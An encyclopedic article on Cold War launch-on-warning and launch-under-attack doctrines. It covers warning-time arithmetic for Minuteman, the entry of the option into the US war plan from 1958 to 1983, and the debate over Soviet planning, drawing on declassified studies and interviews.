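# Launch on warning and launch under attack: Cold War doctrines and the debate over them

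## The choices a missile attack leaves and the minutes available

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an enemy attack but before any attacking warhead has detonated. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered it during the Cold War, and American planners added such an option to their nuclear war plan in 1979. Supporters thought it could keep land-based missiles from being destroyed on the ground and so deter an attack. Critics objected that a president would have to decide on nuclear war within minutes, relying on sensors that can be wrong.

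An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, then the warheads coast through space and fall on their targets. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) works in the same way but can be fired from much closer. The most important American ICBM in this debate is Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that the Air Force deployed from 1962 and eventually built up to a force of a thousand. Each one sits in a silo, a hardened underground shaft that protects it from all but a close hit. But a silo cannot move, and an enemy can learn exactly where it is. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so their missiles don't need to be fired quickly. The pressure to fire quickly arises because an attack could destroy the silos, the bombers on their runways and the command centres that would send the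 orders.

Bombers can take off on an uncertain warning because their crews can turn round. Under a procedure called positive control, crews from Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, flew towards their targets but attacked only if they received a further order. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, noted that missiles offered no such option. Once a Minuteman leaves its silo, it burns through its three stages in about three minutes and nobody can call it back. In a declassified paper from around 1960, published by the National Security Archive (2019), National Security Council staff thought it "questionable" that the United States would ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone.

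### Four responses

A leader who faces a nuclear attack has four broad choices, which differ in what the leader knows when giving the order.

- Pre-emption: the leader strikes first on strategic warning, meaning intelligence that the enemy is preparing an attack. No enemy missile has left the ground.
- Launch on warning: the leader has tactical warning, meaning sensor evidence that missiles are already in flight. No warhead has gone off, so the sensors are all there is to go on.
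- Launch from under attack: the first warheads have detonated and settled any doubt that the attack is real, but more are on the way. Soviet planners treated this as an option of its own.
- Ride-out: the leader absorbs the attack and retaliates with the forces that survive. By then it may be clear who attacked and what they chose to hit, but many of the silos may be gone.

The official American term, launch under attack, causes confusion because it sounds like firing after warheads have begun to land. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as carrying out the war plan after tactical warning and "prior to first impact", which makes it the same thing as launch on warning. The Congressional Research Service (1981) reported that the phrase was sometimes used to mean launching only with high confidence that a massive attack was under way, or only after warheads had exploded on American territory.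 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became the best-known critic of launch on warning, told the National Security Archive that one of these looser meanings came from SAC. Some senior commanders had advance instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, but only after an attack was confirmed, and SAC called that delayed response launch under attack.

The timing of a real attack would blur the distinction further. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, is the most detailed declassified treatment of the timing. Its analysts expected submarine missiles to hit Washington and the bomber bases well before Soviet ICBMs could reach the silos. An order meant to save Minuteman from the ICBMs would therefore probably come after nuclear explosions on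 American soil, so they thought "launch on warning" was something of a misnomer. They still used the term for launching missiles before any warhead could burst above the Minuteman fields, and used "flyout under attack" for launching after such bursts had begun but before the main ICBM attack arrived.

### From detection to launch

Infrared satellites give the earliest warning. They detect the hot exhaust of a missile while its engines burn, and McDonnell Douglas expected them to deliver a report within one and a half to two minutes of launch. The American system became known as the Defense Support Program, and its first operational satellite went into orbit in 1971. Satellites can show that missiles have lifted off, where they came from and roughly how many were launched. They are less useful for predicting where the warheads will land, because the exhaust disappears when the engines stop.

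Radar tracks the objects themselves. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations in Alaska, Greenland and England, could report ICBMs 12 to 15 minutes after launch and estimate when and where they would hit. It faced north, so a missile from a submarine off the American coast could bypass it. To cover that gap, the Air Force converted eight air-defence radars on the east and west coasts, which according to Wainstein and colleagues gave three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine strike. These radars had at most an even chance of detecting a single missile, although McDonnell Douglas considered the detection of five or more virtually certain. A fourth system, which the Air Force retired in 1974, bounced radio signals between the ground and the ionosphere across the Soviet Union and China and looked for the disturbance that a rising missile makes. It detected 198 of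 210 Soviet ICBM tests in 1966 and 1967, but could only roughly estimate how many missiles had been launched and from where.

Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. McDonnell Douglas argued that the chance of two such systems producing simultaneous, matching false alarms was "infinitesimal". That is plausible for sensor faults, which are independent of each other, but less reassuring about the warning system as a whole. A U.S. Senate report divided that system into sensors, the computer centres that analyse and distribute their data, and the command posts that judge what the data mean. A fault in a computer centre can corrupt reports from several sensors at once.

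Even accurate data may leave a president knowing little about an attack. Wainstein and colleagues wrote that in exercises with the radars of the 1960s, leaders had to choose a response knowing only that a more or less large number of warheads was coming, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had sent them. They could not tell whether the attacker had spared cities or the government, although under the war plan they were supposed to choose targets on that basis. Satellites were expected to provide more information about an attack, and many officials valued this more than the extra minutes of warning.

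*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) describes the modern procedure. Warning officers assess the data, and if the threat looks real, an emergency conference connects the president with the senior advisers who can be reached in time. The head of Strategic Command, SAC's nuclear successor, briefs the president on the options and their consequences. Once the president chooses one, the Pentagon war room asks for a code from a card called the "biscuit" to confirm the president's identity, which takes seconds. The war room then needs a couple of minutes to format and send the order. The order specifies the war plan and the time of the strike, and it includes a code that unlocks the weapons and another that must match one in each crew's safe. Minuteman crews can finish their checklist in a little more than a minute.

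### The arithmetic

McDonnell Douglas worked out the same sequence for the Minuteman force of 1971. Soviet ICBMs needed at least 30 minutes to reach the silos. Warning through the coastal radars took about 200 seconds, sending the order took four minutes, and the launch crews took 11 minutes to decode it, verify it and begin the launch. That makes 1,100 seconds, or a little over 18 minutes. A missile then needed about two and a half minutes of flight before explosions near its base ceased to threaten it, though the study's tables allow for the full 175 seconds of powered flight. The resulting total of 1,275 seconds, or just over 21 minutes, includes no time for the president to decide.

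The 11 minutes surprised the analysts. The Air Force had set the interval to suit its slowest crew, because five launch control centres shared each squadron of 50 missiles and any one of them could cancel another's launch command. An earlier standard of six minutes had been too short for some crews. Blair told the National Security Archive that the study was mistaken and that crews needed three minutes at most, though he conceded that 11 may have been the standard in the late 1960s. He served from 1972 to 1974 and said he had practised launch on warning a hundred times, so his figure is the better guide to the years when Washington debated the option.

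The table gives both versions in minutes and seconds. The submarine figures are the study's flight times on ordinary trajectories, from 600 seconds for the closer missile fields to 850 seconds for the northernmost.

| | Crews take 11 minutes | Crews take 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3:20 | 3:20 |
| Sending the order | 4:00 | 4:00 |
| Crew action | 11:00 | 3:00 |
| Flight clear of the launch area | 2:30 | 2:30 |
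| Total before any time to decide | 20:50 | 12:50 |
| Left if ICBMs arrive at 30:00 | 9:10 | 17:10 |
| Left if SLBMs arrive at 14:10 | none (6:40 too late) | 1:20 |
| Left if SLBMs arrive at 10:00 | none (10:50 too late) | none (2:50 too late) |

Against ICBMs, then, a president had about nine minutes to decide by the study's figures and about 17 by Blair's. Dual phenomenology shortens both times. BMEWS would confirm the attack 12 to 15 minutes after launch. If the president waited for that confirmation and crews needed three minutes to launch their missiles, five and a half to eight and a half minutes would remain for the decision. If crews needed 11 minutes, the president would have half a minute at most.

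Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) wrote in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND Corporation report, that Minuteman could reach a safe altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, compared with seventeen and a half in the 1971 study and nine and a half with Blair's correction. This assumed that the Air Force would modify its launch procedures, so the figure describes what was achievable, not the practice in 1975. With the same 200-second warning, it would leave nearly 20 minutes for a decision in an ICBM attack. They still concluded that warning would come too late to save the silos from SLBMs.

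The submarine rows of the table support them. The president has at most 80 seconds, and only for the most northerly missile fields. Satellite coverage of the oceans would have given the United States about two more minutes, but McDonnell Douglas pointed out that the Soviet Union could cancel the gain by firing on depressed trajectories, which are lower and quicker. The Congressional Research Service later gave seven minutes as the shortest SLBM flight time.

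### Pindown

Soviet SLBMs of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy silos, but they could have kept Minuteman missiles in the ground by exploding above the missile fields, a tactic called pindown. A missile in powered flight is much more fragile than a silo, and more fragile than the incoming warheads that have to pass through the same space. If submarines began a barrage 10 to 14 minutes into the attack and kept it up until the ICBMs landed, any Minuteman not already clear would have to risk flying through it or wait to be hit. The barrage would reduce the 17 minutes a president seemed to have to the 80 seconds, or leave no time at all.

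McDonnell Douglas showed that such a barrage is difficult to keep up. The best place for the explosions is about 25 nautical miles up and a similar distance north of the silos, where X-rays do most of the damage. The X-rays last only microseconds, so the attacker has to repeat the explosions often enough that no missile can get through between them. Over the Minuteman wing in Montana, even on assumptions that favoured the attacker, this meant three two-megaton bursts every 50 seconds. Pinning down the whole force for 20 minutes would take 600 missiles on station, using the one-megaton warheads that Soviet submarines were thought to carry. Allowing for boats in port, the Soviet Union would need 900 missiles on 56 submarines, and in May 1970 it had 12 submarines of the relevant class. If Minuteman could withstand five times as much radiation, which McDonnell Douglas considered a modest improvement,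 the requirement rose to 225 submarines.

The analysts also proposed a way to fly out through a thinner barrage. The 200 missiles of the Montana wing would leave at six-second intervals from silos chosen at random, so that a single burst could catch at most nine of them and would probably catch three or fewer. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could start a pindown attack before Minuteman escaped, but would not be able to make it effective for several years. That is reassuring about the missiles' survival, but it does not give a president more time, since firing through the barrage still means ordering the launch before the Soviet ICBMs arrive.

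### Why published figures differ

Estimates of the time available for a decision range from a few minutes to nearly half an hour, mostly because writers subtract different things from the missiles' flight time. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis calculate a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes. They subtract only the time needed to launch American missiles, which they put at two minutes for ICBMs and 12 for SLBMs, from an ICBM flight time of 30 minutes. Detection, assessment, briefing and decision must all fit into the remaining time. They also quote a 2012 estimate by Global Zero, a disarmament group, that the president personally would have "at most twelve minutes".

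Blair's figure of six minutes or less is narrower still, covering only the president's own deliberation in some high-threat situations, after a briefing that may last as little as 30 seconds. The three to seven minutes that Wainstein and colleagues gave for the coastal radars are the warning time before subtracting the time needed to assess the attack, decide and launch.

The shortest window for a response closes when submarine missiles attack American command and communications systems, before any warhead reaches a silo. A 1981 Defense Department study, which the National Security Archive has published, put the time between the first missile breaking the surface and those attacks at three and a half minutes. The study found no combination of equipment and procedures that could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send out the order in that time, even with American forces on high alert.

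## How launch under attack entered the American war plan, 1958 to 1983

American officials were discussing launch on warning before the United States had an operational ICBM. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), an annotated collection of declassified documents, traced the idea to May 1958, when Robert Fearey, a State Department official, was considering whether a president would have time to consult the British prime minister before retaliating against a Soviet attack. Fearey saw no chance of consultation if bombs were already falling, but thought that if sensors had detected an attack on its way, "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. A year later Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower on science, told him that infrared sensors could give the United States time to fire its missiles before Soviet missiles destroyed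 them.

Other officials questioned the need for such speed. In June 1960 Gerard Smith, the head of policy planning at the State Department, objected when NATO's commander asked for a missile force "ready to react two to five minutes after warning". Smith didn't see why missiles designed to survive an attack needed an "instant reaction". A month later, the National Security Council planners who had doubts about firing "irrecallable" missiles on warning stressed the value of bomb alarms, which report actual nuclear explosions. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related case in public. The introduction to his *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. A force that could survive an attack would give leaders time to find out whether an alarm was false.

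Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961, thought launch on warning was feasible but apparently didn't want it. In November 1961 he told a senator that 15 minutes' warning was enough to assess an attack, consult the president and launch the alert bombers and many of the Atlas missiles, the first American ICBMs. Burr doubted this, because Atlas needed fuelling before launch. A witness recalled that McNamara was "furious" when General Bernard Schriever argued that MIDAS, a proposed infrared warning satellite, would make launch on warning possible. McNamara reportedly answered that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

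Minuteman nevertheless gave the Air Force a missile suited to the tactic. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that the first 20 missiles, once on normal alert, could all launch in 30 seconds. The Minuteman force's main targets were about 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other installations that planners wanted to destroy before they could threaten the United States or its allies. To allow for failures, the Air Force assigned an average of 1.67 missiles to each target, or about a thousand in all. By early 1968, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), SAC had also assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles to Soviet missile defences.

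SAC's planners considered launch on warning in 1968 because they feared pindown, a submarine barrage over the missile fields that would keep American missiles from launching. They wrote that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer", but they judged it "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive suggests that this was because the president would lose control. The planners expected the political objections to weaken as warning improved and presidential decisions became faster. To adopt the doctrine, SAC would also have had to change its safety rules and crew checklists.

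### Warning satellites and the arms talks

Some of the first politicians to promote launch on warning were opponents of missile defence. In 1969 Senator Albert Gore Sr. and others apparently suggested that the tactic could protect Minuteman without an expensive system of interceptors. The Nixon White House wanted to dismiss this as "dangerous and irresponsible". In a briefing paper for Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, Lawrence Lynn reported that half of the initial alerts from the over-the-horizon radio system were false. But he expected the new infrared satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, which helps explain why the idea became more attractive once satellites were in orbit. According to Science for the People's *Launch On Warning*, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered the tactic technically viable in 1969 but feared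 what it would lead to if the Soviet Union launched a small or accidental attack.

The subject came up again in 1970 at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, when the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy strike arrived. Gerard Smith, now leading the American delegation, replied some weeks later that it would be "very dangerous" to fire missiles on signals that might be wrong. He acknowledged that Soviet uncertainty about American plans could have "some deterrent value", but thought it riskier to let the Soviets misunderstand American policy. On 19 May he quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy.

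Two members of Smith's delegation took the idea more seriously. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, worried that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on its large SS-9 missile. The United States could then develop a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or replace its land-based missiles with sea-based ones. Nitze thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but that Minuteman's vulnerability might force the country to adopt it. Harold Brown, then president of Caltech, wanted the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning without a doctrine that required it. He argued that the ability alone would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff replied that the ability could tempt either side to act too soon in a crisis.

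Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, explained how a president might use the extra information from satellites and new radars. If the Soviet Union attacked the silos, the president could send 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles against military targets away from cities and hope to prevent further escalation. This option assumed that the president would quickly understand the attack and that Soviet leaders would recognise the response as limited while both sides' missiles were in flight. A 1970 Pentagon review panel was much less confident, warning that without confirmed nuclear explosions, perhaps "no President could be sure" that an attack was in progress.

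### Why the silos seemed vulnerable

Minuteman vulnerability was the fear that accurate Soviet missiles carrying several warheads could destroy most American silos in a first strike. When each missile has one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for every silo. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send warheads to separate targets, so a missile with ten warheads can attack five silos with two warheads each.

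The standard formula for the probability that one warhead destroys a silo is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. CEP, or circular error probable, measures accuracy as the distance from the aim point within which half of the warheads land. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power and shrinks roughly with the cube root of the blast pressure that the silo can withstand. Halving the CEP therefore raises the kill probability as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. To cancel that gain, the defender would have to build the silo to withstand about eight times the blast pressure.

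According to the Congressional Research Service (1981), the Soviet Union had more than four times as many ICBM warheads as SAC had silos, or more than 4,200 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan silos. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union aims two warheads from different missiles at each silo, that 80 percent of the warheads work, and that their CEP is half the lethal radius. A warhead that works then has a 94 percent chance of destroying its silo. Allowing for failures, one warhead has a 75 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have a 94 percent chance. The attack uses 2,108 warheads, at most half the Soviet stock, and leaves about 66 silos. If the CEP equals the lethal radius, the same attack leaves about 379.

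Estimates of when the Soviet Union would reach this accuracy varied. In 1971 the Defense Department expected a threat by the middle of the decade, while the intelligence agencies expected it later. Brown, who became defense secretary in 1977, forecast in his report for fiscal 1981 that most silos would be at risk "within a year or two". *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a Heritage Foundation paper on the MX missile, quoted his advice to assume, "for planning purposes", that a surprise attack could destroy the ICBM force. In 2008 Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet nuclear forces, concluded from Soviet archival records that American estimates had overstated the threat to the silos. A mistake about accuracy could matter a great deal, since doubling the CEP in the calculation above leaves almost six times as many silos intact.

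Even a successful attack on the silos would not have disarmed the United States. A critic interviewed by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, recalled that Nitze's charts showed two warheads destroying a Minuteman missile but left out the roughly 600 missiles on American submarines. Bombers on alert might also have escaped, although the Congressional Research Service warned that multiple-warhead missiles on Soviet submarines could strike their dispersal airfields and escape routes.

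Nitze worried about what a president could do with the forces left after a Soviet first strike. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, is named after his account of such an attack. He feared that a president without accurate ICBMs would have to either attack Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones, or give in. American submarine missiles of the time were poor weapons against hardened silos, but they could attack many other military targets, so a president would have had more than those two options.

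### Alternatives to launching quickly

The Air Force's answer was MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Putting it in ordinary silos would only have made each silo a more valuable target, so engineers looked for other places to put it. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* describes a 1980 Pentagon list of 30 concepts, most of which either kept missiles moving over large areas or moved them among many possible launch sites. President Carter chose to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who couldn't tell which shelters held missiles would have to attack them all.

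Other proposals had different drawbacks. Interceptors could defend the silos or shelters, but would require a new missile defence system. Small submarines could hide MX at sea, as existing submarines hid their missiles, but would take years to build. Aircraft could carry it, but would have to take off in time to escape an attack. Some analysts proposed relying on submarines and bombers alone. Launch under attack did not require a new way of basing the missile.

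The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, found five feasible ways of basing MX: shelters, shelters with missile defence, small submarines, aircraft, and launch under attack. All had serious risks, costs or drawbacks, and the study expected none to protect the missile much before the end of the 1980s. Its chapter *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)* found that communications drove the cost of the whole scheme only for launch under attack. The chapter judged acceptable communications technically possible for all five, but thought it would be extremely difficult to build a system that could survive every contingency. A communications failure would be particularly damaging for launch under attack, because the missiles would still be in their silos when the attack arrived.

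### The option enters the war plan

The Pentagon studied the option in detail during Carter's review of nuclear strategy. In June 1978 Murray sent Brown the *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force*, which apparently treated launch on warning as an existing capability. The analysts thought a credible capability might deter a first strike by leaving Soviet leaders uncertain of its result, but they rejected it as a substitute for modernising the missiles. A president and all potential successors would need to know the warning system thoroughly, and authority would have to pass quickly to someone else if communications with the president failed. The analysts also objected in principle, writing that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

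That November, Brown sent Carter a wider review of targeting, the *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (1978), which explained that no plan existed for launching the ICBMs alone. Firing them at their existing targets would kill many Soviet civilians and probably bring retaliation against American cities, yet those targets together served no specific objective. The reviewers warned that relying on launch under attack would increase the risk of accidental war, and that a president should not face a "use or lose" choice if other options existed. They still recommended an ICBM-only option with a defined purpose and fewer civilian deaths. Brown told Carter that he would develop this option because the missiles would become vulnerable in the early 1980s and remain so for years.

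The Pentagon planned to have this launch-under-attack option ready in 1981 or 1982, and to add it to the war plan only once it fitted the new system of smaller attack options. But an option that used only Minuteman missiles was already in SIOP-5D, the version of the war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979. Its targets do not seem to have met the review's standard.

William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked for the option's removal a week later. In the White House memorandum *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), he argued that the warning system could not reliably show that the ICBMs were under attack, and that the enemy would probably disable it. The option targeted empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, and he could not see what it would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". If the president ordered a larger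 attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads that followed, an effect called fratricide. News of the option might also leak and look like an admission of strategic inferiority. Planners might have reduced the fratricide by changing the timing, but his objection to the targets was harder to answer because Brown's own reviewers had asked for a clear objective.

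Odom had also just experienced the time pressure himself. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke him on 3 October with a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon, and he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. His memorandum probably got no further than Brzezinski. Seven months later, in *Nuclear Employment PD*, Odom and Welch (1980) forwarded the final text of a presidential directive that endorsed planning for the option.

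Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980. It stated that American policy was "not to rely on" launching nuclear weapons on warning, but it ordered plans that would give the president that option, especially for vulnerable ICBMs. The two instructions are compatible because a president could have a plan for launching early without being committed to it, and the other forces would still be available for a later response.

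The Reagan administration soon learned how hard the plan would be to carry out. The 1981 study that found three and a half minutes too short for assessing an attack and sending an order also rated the probability of "assured execution" as "extremely low". Reagan's advisers responded by trying to improve the command system. In October 1981 National Security Decision Directive 13, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, replaced Carter's directive. It repeated that the United States would not rely on an irrevocable launch on warning, though it should be ready to send off its bombers, which it could recall. It dropped Carter's explicit order to plan for launching ICBMs on warning and called instead for leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Launch under attack stayed in the war plan, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles after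 SAC argued that Minuteman alone could not meet the plan's objectives.

### Does ambiguity deter?

The case for ambiguity was that a Soviet leader considering a first strike would need to be confident that American missiles would still be in their silos when the Soviet warheads arrived. If the missiles had already been launched, the attack could waste thousands of warheads on empty silos and bring severe retaliation. Builder and his RAND colleagues therefore recommended developing the ability to launch under attack without announcing a policy of doing so. They did not think the survival of ICBMs was important enough to justify a commitment to launch. In a 1979 article in *International Security*, the physicist Richard Garwin also presented launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence.

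At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Kissinger and Pentagon leaders favoured ambiguity about whether the United States would launch under attack. Brent Scowcroft, by then national security adviser, added that looking irrational to Soviet leaders on this point did the United States no harm. The Air Force proposed sending a more visible signal by launching a test Minuteman missile from California in response to a satellite warning. The deputy defense secretary cancelled the demonstration, perhaps because he expected too much controversy.

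Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, told the same meeting that launch on warning was "accident prone". He repeated the objection in the *Washington Post* in June 1980, under the headline "The Growing Risk of War by Accident". *Launch under Attack* (Steinbruner 1984) treated the pressure to adopt the tactic as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. Garwin's argument is strongest if the main danger is a deliberate attack by a calculating enemy. A reputation for firing quickly does nothing to prevent a mistaken warning, so Iklé's objection is strongest if that is the main danger.

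There is little evidence that the 1979 option added much deterrence. Ten years earlier, Soviet officials were already talking as if both sides would launch on warning. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack. At the 1970 talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov suggested that American military manuals already assumed such a launch. These remarks may have been negotiating tactics, but they suggest that uncertainty about whether the United States would launch on warning existed before SIOP-5D. The option in Presidential Directive 59 was also secret and, according to the National Security Archive, never leaked to the press. The fast missiles and warning satellites, which Soviet planners could see, were more likely to influence them than the secret option.

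Launching early would also have done little to limit the damage of a Soviet attack. In an interview with the American Archive of Public Broadcasting (1987), Garwin pointed out that after striking first, Soviet leaders would have their remaining missiles ready to launch under attack. Even American submarine missiles would probably take ten minutes or more to reach Soviet silos, so the missiles there could leave first. This supports Odom's complaint about empty silos and removes much of the military reason for rushing the decision.

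By 1983 Congress and the administration were still arguing over where to put MX. Reagan appointed the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, which Scowcroft chaired and Brown and Kissinger advised. Its members reasoned that the Soviet Union would struggle to surprise the bombers and the silos in the same attack. If it launched submarine missiles and ICBMs at the same time, explosions at the bomber bases would come more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBMs reached the silos. The president could fire Minuteman in that interval, after the United States had been hit. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, most of the alert bombers would have time to escape.

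The commission therefore considered silo vulnerability less urgent than many people had in the 1970s. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small missile with one warhead, which would be a less attractive target. Its argument about a simultaneous launch still depended on a president and a command system surviving the first submarine strikes, and the 1981 study had given little reason to expect that either would.

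## What Soviet forces planned and what Russia says now

American officials argued over launch on warning without knowing whether Soviet leaders planned to use it, and historians still disagree about whether they did. *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (Blair, 1993) argues that both countries' command systems were highly vulnerable to attack and had evolved towards launch on warning. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) argues that Soviet planners considered launch on warning and rejected it. According to Podvig, they first chose to ride out an attack, then moved towards launch from under attack in the 1980s.

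The evidence is thin on both sides. The National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as "largely undocumented". Podvig relies on memoirs, the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, and conversations with Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. The other main source is *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a set of interviews with Soviet officers and officials collected for the Pentagon. Many interviewees disliked tape recorders, so some of the records are summaries written from notes or memory.

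### Three Russian terms

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. Khromov distinguished three kinds of response:

| Russian term | Literal meaning | When the missiles leave | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Meeting strike | On sensor warning, before any detonation | Launch on warning |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | Retaliatory-meeting strike | After the first detonations, during the attack | Launch from under attack |
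| *Otvetnyy udar* | Retaliatory strike | After the attack | Ride-out |

Khromov wrote these definitions by hand in a copy of Podvig's reference book on Russian nuclear forces, which used categories from the American debate. Western writers often translated *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning. A Soviet officer who described preparations for such a strike could therefore seem to confirm a policy of launch on warning when, by Khromov's definition, he was describing something else.

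At least one senior Soviet officer used the term in the American sense, so mistranslation can't explain the whole dispute. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Strategic Rocket Forces' control systems, told Hines in 1992 that the main aim was a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected". Satellites would report an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. A launch order would reach every site in 13 seconds and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, so leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide after the radar confirmation. Korobushin called this an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike and said that Soviet planners had based all their force calculations on it.

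This is the strongest evidence against Podvig's view. The engineers and officers who built the system may have used the term more loosely than Khromov did, or a summary of an hour's conversation may have left out a distinction. Neither would explain the timings, which make sense only if Soviet forces could launch missiles before the first warhead landed.

### From ride-out to launch from under attack

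For most of the 1960s the Soviet Union had no settled plan for using its missiles. The early ones stood on duty without warheads, and planners assumed a crisis would give them time to prepare. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko and other commanders wanted to be able to pre-empt an American attack because they doubted they could retaliate after one. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed both pre-emption and launch on warning, and witnesses recalled that he forbade officials even to discuss the question.

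The choice of ride-out came from a dispute among missile designers in the second half of the 1960s, which insiders called the "small civil war". Rival design bureaus disagreed about how the country would use its missiles, and therefore which ones it should build. A high-level government commission recommended ride-out, which Podvig calls a "deep second strike". This strategy required hardened silos and favoured missiles with several warheads, because each surviving missile could hit more targets.

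Podvig gives two main reasons why Soviet planners rejected launch on warning at this point. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet radars would detect an attack too late to leave much time for a decision. Soviet planners also expected to be able to retaliate even after losing most of their land-based missiles. One document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Soviet leaders considered this enough, they had less reason to launch quickly.

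In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began an expensive programme to make launch from under attack possible. Engineers hardened the missiles so that they could leave their silos even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. The R-36M2, a version of the missile NATO called the SS-18, had a black coating to help it fly through a nuclear cloud. According to Khromov, the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. This spending supports Podvig's view, since missiles that leave before any warhead lands need such protection much less.

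In the late 1970s the U.S. State Department reported that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could launch in about three minutes from normal readiness. American analysts had previously thought that only a small part of the force kept its guidance gyroscopes running all the time. William Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski that the new speed made launch on warning feasible for the Soviet Union.

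Podvig told the National Security Archive that Soviet ICBMs could launch two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike, with a 90-second pause and a 60-second launch cycle. But he thought missiles with constantly spinning gyroscopes may not have entered service until the early 1980s. A quick launch is as useful under attack as on warning, so even if the American figure is correct, it doesn't show which one Soviet leaders intended.

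Georgy Arbatov in 1969 and Vladimir Semenov in April 1970 spoke of emptying silos on warning of an attack. Their remarks seem to support Blair, but they can't have been describing an existing capability. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) dates the first operational Soviet missile-warning complex to August 1970, and Korobushin said that missiles suited to a quick response arrived only in the mid-1970s. Arbatov and Semenov may have known of a plan, or they may have wanted to persuade the Americans that attacking Soviet silos would be pointless.

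### Why Moscow had less time

American warning radars were well forward of the missile fields, while Soviet radars stood around the edge of the country and so detected missiles from the United States later in flight. Satellites could detect a launch, but the Soviet military accepted its first satellite system for service only in December 1982. Even then, the satellites didn't give leaders much more time to decide. As the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) explained in *Stabilizing Decisions*, leaders still had to wait for radar data on where the missiles were heading.

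Korobushin's figures put radar confirmation about 16 minutes after the satellite report, while Ryabikhin puts it only about a minute after. The longer gap is more plausible for an ICBM launched from the United States, because its engines stop long before it rises above a Soviet radar's horizon. A minute may be right for a missile fired from a submarine near the Soviet coast.

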